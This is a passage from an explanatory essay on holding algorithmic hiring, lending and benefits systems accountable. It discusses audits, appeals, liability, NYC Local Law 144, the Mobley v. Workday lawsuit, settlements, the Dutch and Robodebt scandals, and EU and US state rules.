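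3. **Collecting artefacts.** They gather documents such as datasheets and model cards, and note what is missing.
4. **Testing.** They look for failures, including failures that affect particular groups.
5. **Reflection.** They weigh the risks against the company's principles and recommend changes, or advise against launching.

Internal auditors can see code and data that outsiders can't, and can act before anyone is harmed. But they work for the company they are judging, and the ethics staff in earlier interviews had no power to stop a launch. In Bovens's terms, the auditors are a forum only if managers have to answer them. Cooper and colleagues would also audit each stage of development separately, because a single test at the end may reveal a gap without showing where it arose.

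In an *impact assessment*, an organisation predicts how a system will affect people and says what it will do about the risks. Jacob Metcalf and colleagues argued in 2021 that someone has to decide which effects count as impacts and how to measure them, and that the result may be a poor substitute for the harm itself. The retail chain, for example, could report an impact ratio of 0.85 without mentioning applicants whom the same model has also rejected at nine other employers. Measures of harm therefore raise the same problem of construct validity as the measures of illness discussed earlier. Such omissions should be less likely if affected people help define the impacts and can change the measures, not just comment on them.

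An *independent audit* removes the employer's control over the findings, but only if the auditor has enough access. To audit the chain's hiring, an outsider would need the scores, the applicants' groups and later outcomes, and permission to rerun an application with one fact changed. The vendor holds some of this and the chain holds the rest, including the recruiters' decisions. An audit that only the vendor commissions will probably not look beyond the scores to those decisions.

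Payment can also weaken an auditor's independence. Meta pays the reviewer of its housing advertisements, and an auditor who depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Amsterdam's officials ran the journalists' tests on confidential records and returned only totals, which weakens privacy as a reason to refuse access.

Katyal suggests protecting whistleblowers, alongside codes of conduct and impact statements, because employees can know what a company hides from outsiders. Katyal argues for relying on private companies because US legislators were reluctant to act. However, the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to adopt voluntary measures. Legal protection for whistleblowers doesn't depend on companies volunteering, but it still requires an employee who recognises the problem and is willing to risk their career.

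### Appeals

An appeal gives the affected person a direct way to demand an answer. The organisation has to tell people that it used software in deciding to reject them, explain the main reasons and let them correct mistakes. A reviewer then needs the time, information and authority to reverse the decision. If the reviewer sees only the original score, the appeal adds little.

A reviewer who decides every appeal correctly can still widen a disparity. The chain's first screen wrongly rejected 20 suitable people from group A and 10 from group B, which is 20% of the suitable people in each group. Suppose that only suitable people appeal and that every appeal succeeds. Half of the wrongly rejected people in group A appeal, but only a fifth of those in group B do, perhaps because they expect to lose.

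| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable people rejected at first | 20 | 10 |
| Successful appeals | 10 | 2 |
| False negative rate afterwards | 10% | 16% |
| Applicants who advance in the end | 110 of 200 | 72 of 200 |

Every appeal corrected an injustice, yet the false negative rates are no longer equal and the impact ratio has dropped from 0.70 to about 0.65. Appeals are still worth having because they helped 12 people individually, which a metric would not have done. But an organisation needs to track who appeals, because it cannot rely on individuals to discover a pattern that appears only in the totals.

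### When records become a formality

Sceptics expect staff to complete this paperwork without thinking, as practitioners feared they would with fairness checklists. *Accountability Capture* (2025) examines how keeping records for accountability can reshape oversight. Staff may start to favour decisions that are easy to document, such as accepting a score rather than overriding it and explaining why.

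Bovens's model helps to identify when the sceptics are right. A document achieves little if no forum has to read it, can ask about it or can act on it. Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check stayed out of date, apparently because nobody had to correct it. A record also needs to be specific enough that someone could show it to be false, as with "the impact ratio was 0.84 among 2,000 applicants in March" rather than "We take fairness seriously".

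Without records, even imperfect ones, there is often no evidence, which is why Barcelona's auditor could not trace the gap between women and men to its source.

### When responsibility is shared

According to the online law journal Jotwell's review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper, most proposed rules assume that some entity has the power to control a system. If nobody has that power, a rule aimed at one company may miss the cause of the harm, and a rule aimed at everyone involved may let each party blame the others.

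The philosopher John Ladd pointed out in 1989 that one person's responsibility does not cancel another's. When several parties cause a harm, courts in many countries already let the victim recover the full amount from any one wrongdoer, who can then seek contributions from the rest. The companies and their lawyers dispute each party's share, and the victim does not have to wait for the result.

Cooper and colleagues go further and recommend *strict liability* for a range of harms to which many people contribute. A strictly liable company must compensate victims even if nobody proves it was at fault. If the law places this duty on whoever can best prevent the harm, victims no longer bear the losses from "bad luck" and the company has a strong reason to take care. Nissenbaum had advised keeping liability separate from accountability. A company that pays compensation without an inquiry may never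 have to explain what went wrong, so strict liability can help victims without fixing the cause.

Strict liability is also harder to apply to unfair decisions than to physical injuries such as radiation burns, because it can be unclear who was harmed. At the chain, the second of two equally accurate screens would have advanced ten more people from group B than the first. If the second screen advanced everyone the first did, then ten of the 130 people the first rejected lost an interview because of the choice of screen. Without knowing which ten, a court could say only that each person had about an 8% chance of being one of them, well below the "more likely than not" standard in most civil cases. A group claim or a regulator's penalty avoids this difficulty because it depends on the total rather than on any one applicant's case.

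### Whether strict duties discourage measurement

An organisation that measures a disparity creates evidence that others can use against it, so rules meant to hold companies accountable for unfair results may discourage them from looking for any. How serious this objection is depends on the incentives, which a simple model can illustrate. Suppose that losing a discrimination claim would cost the chain $2 million and repairing its screen would cost $300,000. The probabilities below are invented, and the model ignores the cost of measuring.

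| The chain's choice | Cost of repair | Chance of losing a claim | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not measure | $0 | 5% | $100,000 |
| Measures but does not repair | $0 | 30% | $600,000 |
| Measures and repairs | $300,000 | 1% | $320,000 |

If the chain cares only about money, it will choose not to measure. Raising the penalty for a lost claim above $7.5 million would make measuring and repairing the cheapest choice. A legislator could also treat missing records as evidence against the company. If this raised the probability in the first row to 30%, not measuring would cost $600,000, and repair would be the better choice even at the original penalty. A weak duty that punishes only those who keep records is therefore the kind most likely to discourage measurement.

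Legislators could protect companies from having their own fairness tests used against them. This would reduce the legal risk of testing, but if the protection had no time limit, a company could find a disparity and leave it unfixed. Limiting the protection to a set repair period would keep some of the pressure to fix it.

Public bodies can also harm their reputations by being open about their tests. Amsterdam let journalists examine its tests and was criticised, whereas the UWV kept its analysis of fines to itself and avoided criticism until journalists revealed it. When Amsterdam dropped its model, it returned the work to its caseworkers. If the duty to measure covers only software, an organisation can escape scrutiny by going back to human decisions, which are harder to measure.

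## What laws, lawsuits and inquiries have achieved

Legal accountability helps people only if a legislature or court creates a duty, someone enforces it, and the organisation then treats people differently. A duty can exist for years without enforcement or change. Companies also sometimes change without a duty, and one of the best-documented improvements began with bad publicity.

### Naming the vendors

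*Gender Shades* showed that three commercial programs misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test on newer versions of those programs and added programs from two other companies.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
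|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies greatly reduced their error rates, while the two newcomers, Amazon and Kairos, made about as many errors as the others had at first. General progress in the field is therefore unlikely to explain the whole change. But the comparison is imperfect, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos the first time and they may have improved too. The named companies could also have tuned their software to the benchmark, so the new figures may overstate how well it worked on other photographs. Lower error rates did not settle whether anyone should use software to guess a person's gender, and in 2022 Microsoft decided to withdraw that feature.

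Publicity worked here because outsiders could buy access to the programs, test them all on the same photographs and publish one striking number. A rejected applicant can't test an employer's screening tool this way. New York City tried to solve this problem by requiring employers to publish such numbers themselves.

### What New York City's audit law measures

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), the city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

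If the software selects applicants, the auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If it scores them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and still comply, although it might be breaking other laws. The audit doesn't cover age or disability. It also doesn't test whether the tool predicts job performance, so a tool that chose applicants at random could do well.

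The median is a poor guide to what happens to applicants when an employer interviews only those with the highest scores. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply to the retail chain, and it interviews the top tenth:

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored above the median | 520 | 480 | 0.92 |
| Scored in the top tenth | 130 | 70 | 0.54 |

The chain would publish the first ratio, but the second describes who gets an interview.

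In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed 116 audits from 44 published reports. Many audits lacked demographic data for some applicants, and including those applicants could change the result. Suppose a tool advances 200 of 400 applicants known to be in group A and 180 of 400 known to be in group B, a ratio of 0.9. It also advances 40 of another 200 applicants who did not state their group. If all 200 belong to group B, that group's selection rate is 220 out of 600, or about 37%, and the ratio falls to 0.73. This worst case for group B is unlikely, but an audit that excludes these applicants can't rule it out. When Gerchick and colleagues accounted for missing data, they found that many of the tools could fall below the four-fifths threshold.

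Auditors may also combine applicants from different jobs and different employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) notes that the city's guidance doesn't distinguish between a pooled impact ratio and a ratio for each position. Its worked example appears to merge all the data, including data a vendor has collected from several employers. Pooling can hide disparities in parts of the data, as it did in Barcelona, and an employer may publish figures that mostly describe other companies' applicants.

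### Few published audits and little enforcement

For the *Null Compliance* study, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%). The researchers could not say how many of the other employers had broken the law, so these low rates do not establish widespread disobedience.

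The difficulty comes from the city's definition, which covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The retail chain could therefore tell its recruiters to give the score and work experience equal weight, and decide that it needs no audit, while a competitor with identical software might need one. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

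Of the 386 impact ratios in the 13 different reports collected, 96% were above 0.8. This is weak evidence that hiring software in the city is fair, because employers had good reasons to withhold bad results. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published audit could help someone bring one. Suppose 60 employers get good audit results and 40 get bad ones. If all 60 publish their audits but only four of the 40 do, about 94% of the published audits will be good.

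It is also hard to tell from the published reports whether anything has improved. The city keeps no central collection of them, and Gerchick and colleagues noticed that employers or auditors often replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. One report disappeared from its website before they could check their data against it. They searched for more than a year and found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, a list of the largest US firms.

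The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, but it waits for complaints, and applicants seldom know enough to complain. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had received only two complaints in those two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one apparent violation, but the comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The city has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

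Local Law 144 has produced some public information and a market for auditors. No one knows whether it has made hiring fairer, and Wright and colleagues argue that the law's design makes it impossible to find out.

### *Mobley v. Workday*: the vendor as agent

Local Law 144 puts duties on employers, although most of them rent their software from vendors. A lawsuit against Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use, may determine how far US discrimination law applies to vendors.

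Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software, and that he was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

Workday argued that it could not be liable because it only supplies software and is not an employer. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it a task they have traditionally done themselves, such as rejecting applicants. By contrast, a company that makes spreadsheets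 is not an agent when an employer uses its software to sort workers by age, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire.

At the hearing, Lin asked Workday's lawyers about an imaginary vendor that knowingly sells a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling the employers. The lawyers accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be. Lin thought the word "agent" was meant to fill this gap. Her reading of the word deals with one version of the problem of many hands.

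Lin allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. She also ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, since Mobley had found the vacancies himself.

At the stage of these rulings, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they make a plausible claim, so the rulings did not establish that Workday had discriminated. More than 100 rejections were enough for a plausible claim, but they are weak evidence of a disparity. The plaintiffs say employers received over 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and made over 27 million job offers, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about one offer for every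 13 applications. If every application had the same chance, nearly 400 of every million people who sent 100 applications would still receive no offer. Real chances vary from person to person, so the true number would be higher. To prove a disparate impact, the plaintiffs have to compare groups.

### Who made the decisions?

In May 2025, Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to bring their age claims together. Lin reasoned that the central question, whether the software disadvantages older people, was the same for everyone, even if employers gave its output different weight. The test was again easy to meet, and the order's only immediate effect was to let the court notify other applicants and invite them to join. More than 15,000 people did so.

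Workday told the court that it does not recommend applicants or screen them out. Lin replied that its website advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations". One of its tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She added that software can be part of a decision without rejecting anyone automatically. For example, a recruiter with 500 applications may never open those labelled "low".

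In June 2026 Lin ruled that California's discrimination law can cover applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She also let the plaintiffs argue that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment. In September the plaintiffs asked her to certify a class action covering race, sex, age and disability.

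The plaintiffs say that Workday trains its software on employers' existing staff, which teaches it to favour similar people. They also say that rejections within hours suggest no person read the applications. Workday disputes the claim about training and says that its tools consider only qualifications, that each customer chooses which features to turn on, and that recruiters and managers decide whom to reject.

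On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to refuse the class action and break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which summarises the two filings, Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of the 15,000 people. It also says that the plaintiffs' sworn statements cover 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not, and that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from both groups.

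People joined the case because employers had turned them down, so their accounts would be full of rejections whether or not the software made things worse. This weakens the second argument. Comparing the two sets of employers could be a useful test. If older applicants trail younger ones by more where the features are on, and the employers are otherwise similar, the software is a likely cause. Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so they may be unable to run this test. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age or give an opinion about causes.

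Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that if she breaks up the age group, its members will have to sue individually. Few people could afford to do that over one rejected application. The judge has accused the plaintiffs' lawyers of unreasonable delays, which they dispute, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026). Nearly four years after Mobley sued, the courts have accepted that a vendor can be liable but have not yet examined whether Workday's software treats anyone unfairly.

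### What companies agreed to in settlements

Other cases have ended sooner, usually because the company settled. The EEOC accused iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, of programming its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant exposed the rule by applying twice with different birth dates and getting an interview only with the younger one. The company paid $365,000 in 2023 to more than 200 applicants. This was an unusually easy case because the software contained an explicit age limit. A model that disadvantages older people through dozens of small correlations would be much harder to detect this way.

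SafeRent, a company that scores prospective tenants for landlords, settled a more typical case in 2024. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher and a record of paying her rent, had lost an apartment because of a low score. The plaintiffs argued that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants because it relied on credit history and ignored vouchers, which pay much of a tenant's rent. SafeRent argued, as Workday later did, that it made no final decisions. It agreed to pay about $2.3 million, including legal fees, without admitting wrongdoing. It also changed what landlords will see about future applicants by agreeing not to provide scores for voucher holders for five years unless independent experts have validated the scores.

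The student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million in 2025, also without admitting wrongdoing. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest scored applicants partly by the average default rate at their college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. She also alleged that it trained a model on its own staff's inconsistent decisions, automatically rejected some immigrants, and failed to test its models for unequal effects. The settlement required Earnest to set up a system for overseeing and testing its models. It covered several design choices that researchers have criticised, including the inputs, the training data and the lack of tests.

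Applicants benefit from these settlements only if the new tests and restrictions change who gets a home or a loan. Neither settlement came with published figures showing whether they have. Settlements also leave the disputed facts undecided, so other applicants and companies learn little about which models are unlawful.

Access to evidence seems to matter in such disputes. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) classifies 39 employment cases by how much evidence the affected people could obtain. It records full access and success in the iTutorGroup case, and no access and failure in disputes over the deactivation of Uber and Lyft drivers. The comparison is rough. The drivers' cases failed because of arbitration agreements, which kept the drivers out of court and may also have kept them from the evidence. The list also counts Amazon's internal decision to drop its résumé screener as a success with full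 access, although no applicant had forced the company to explain itself.

### The Dutch and Australian benefit scandals

Governments have caused some of the greatest harm with automated decisions. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud over more than a decade. From 2013 it used a risk model to choose which claims officials should check, and one input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. A small mistake, such as a missing signature, could mean repaying a whole year's benefit. Many families fell tens of thousands of euros into debt, and some lost their homes.

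Officials used the model to help decide whom to investigate, but the punishment came from a strict reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld for years. A fairer model would have spread the investigations more evenly, but that reading of the law would still have ruined people over missing signatures.

A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and blamed ministers, officials, judges and parliament. The cabinet resigned the following month, but this was partly symbolic, because an election was due in March and Mark Rutte became prime minister again afterwards. Public prosecutors decided not to open a criminal case against the tax authority. The data-protection regulator fined it €2.75 million for its unlawful use of nationality data, a fine that one part of the state paid to another. The government promised recognised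 victims at least €30,000 each and cancelled many of their debts, but thousands of families waited years for a full settlement.

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare records with annual income reported to the tax office, without using machine learning. When the two did not match and the recipient could not explain why, the software spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$1,400 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging the A$18,200 over the full year would make it look as if the person had earned A$700 a fortnight while claiming to have no income. The government would then demand money the person did not owe. The method was least accurate for people with irregular work, who are also more likely to need benefits.

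Recipients had to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based only on averaging was unlawful. It later agreed to refund A$721 million and pay A$112 million in compensation to several hundred thousand people. A royal commission, an inquiry with power to compel evidence, called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023 and found that officials had failed to act on legal doubts. The commission's evidence allowed lawyers to reopen the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

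Individuals faced much lighter consequences. An investigation found that 12 current and former public servants, including two former department heads, had breached their code of conduct. The government could penalise only those who still worked for it. The national anti-corruption body first declined to investigate six people whom the royal commission had referred to it, then reversed that decision in 2025.

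Victims in both countries received far more than most people rejected by private companies can expect. Each inquiry could question ministers and demand documents, and traced the process from the original policy to the letters people received. But both inquiries came after years of harm, and parliament or the government ordered them only after enough pressure from parents, welfare recipients, lawyers and journalists.

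### Which decisions the current rules reach

Newer rules are supposed to work earlier, before an organisation harms so many people. They apply to different parts of the decision process:

| Rule | Who has the duty | What it reaches | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Employers in New York City | Publication of selection or scoring rates | The target variable, the actual cut-off and human review |
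| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Developers and deployers | Training data, records, and the people who oversee the system | Any numerical limit on disparities |
| California's employment rules | Employers and their agents | Automated steps in hiring, and record-keeping | A compulsory test for bias |
| Connecticut's SB 5 | Employers | The defence an employer can use after a complaint | Design and testing |

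The EU's AI Act has the widest reach of the four. It classes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk. Developers of these systems must use relevant and sufficiently representative data, examine those data for likely biases, and design the systems so that a person can oversee them. They must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. In limited circumstances, the Act lets developers use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, which removes one obstacle to calculating group metrics.

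Deployers have separate duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, check that any input data they control suit the system's purpose, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers and other affected people that they are using it. Public bodies and some private ones, including banks that score borrowers, must also assess the effects on people's rights before they start using the system. At the retail chain, the vendor would have to examine the managers' old ratings for bias and the chain would have to give its recruiters the authority to reject a score, but neither would have to achieve a particular impact ratio.

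None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In May 2026 *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* still described them as due to start on 2 August. An amendment in force since 27 July has postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The Act has so far had almost no chance to change how employers or lenders treat people, so it is too early to judge its record.

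An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's highest court considered the case of SCHUFA, a German credit agency that said it only supplied scores and left lenders to decide. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Lin's reasoning about Workday was similar, in that a company that supplies a judgement can't escape responsibility merely because someone else issues the rejection.

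In the United States, Colorado tried to cover the whole process with its 2024 AI Act, which required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers also had to assess each system's effects and let people appeal to a human. After businesses objected to the cost, legislators postponed the Act and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and concentrates on notices, explanations and human review. It will therefore help individuals who ask about a decision more than it helps groups whose disadvantage appears only in aggregate data.

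Since October 2026, Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Mills calls this the strictest employer-liability provision in any US state. Its practical effect may be modest, because federal courts had already held that employers remain responsible for decisions they delegate, and the provision does not require anyone to look for disparities.

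California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, partly offset companies' incentive not to test their systems for bias. They confirm that discrimination law covers automated decisions and that an employer's agents can include companies that screen applicants on its behalf. A court can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good the test was and how the employer responded to the results, so an employer that never tested has a weaker defence. Employers must also keep data from these systems for four years, long enough for a plaintiff to use them.

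### The federal retreat

State rules matter more because the federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give these cases the lowest priority. The EEOC then decided that by the end of September it would close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact, leaving workers to sue on their own. In December the Justice Department repealed its rules against unequal effects in programmes that receive federal money. That month the president also ordered the department to challenge state AI laws, and he criticised Colorado's by name.

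Mobley's case shows the EEOC's change of direction. In 2024, the agency opposed Workday's attempt to end his lawsuit, citing its own guidance on adverse impact and AI. It later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

Congress has not repealed disparate-impact liability under Title VII, but the EEOC, the main public enforcer, has withdrawn from enforcing it. The EEOC can demand an employer's records before going to court. An applicant who sues alone needs those records to show how the software treated other applicants, but usually has to persuade a judge that the claim is plausible before seeing any of them.
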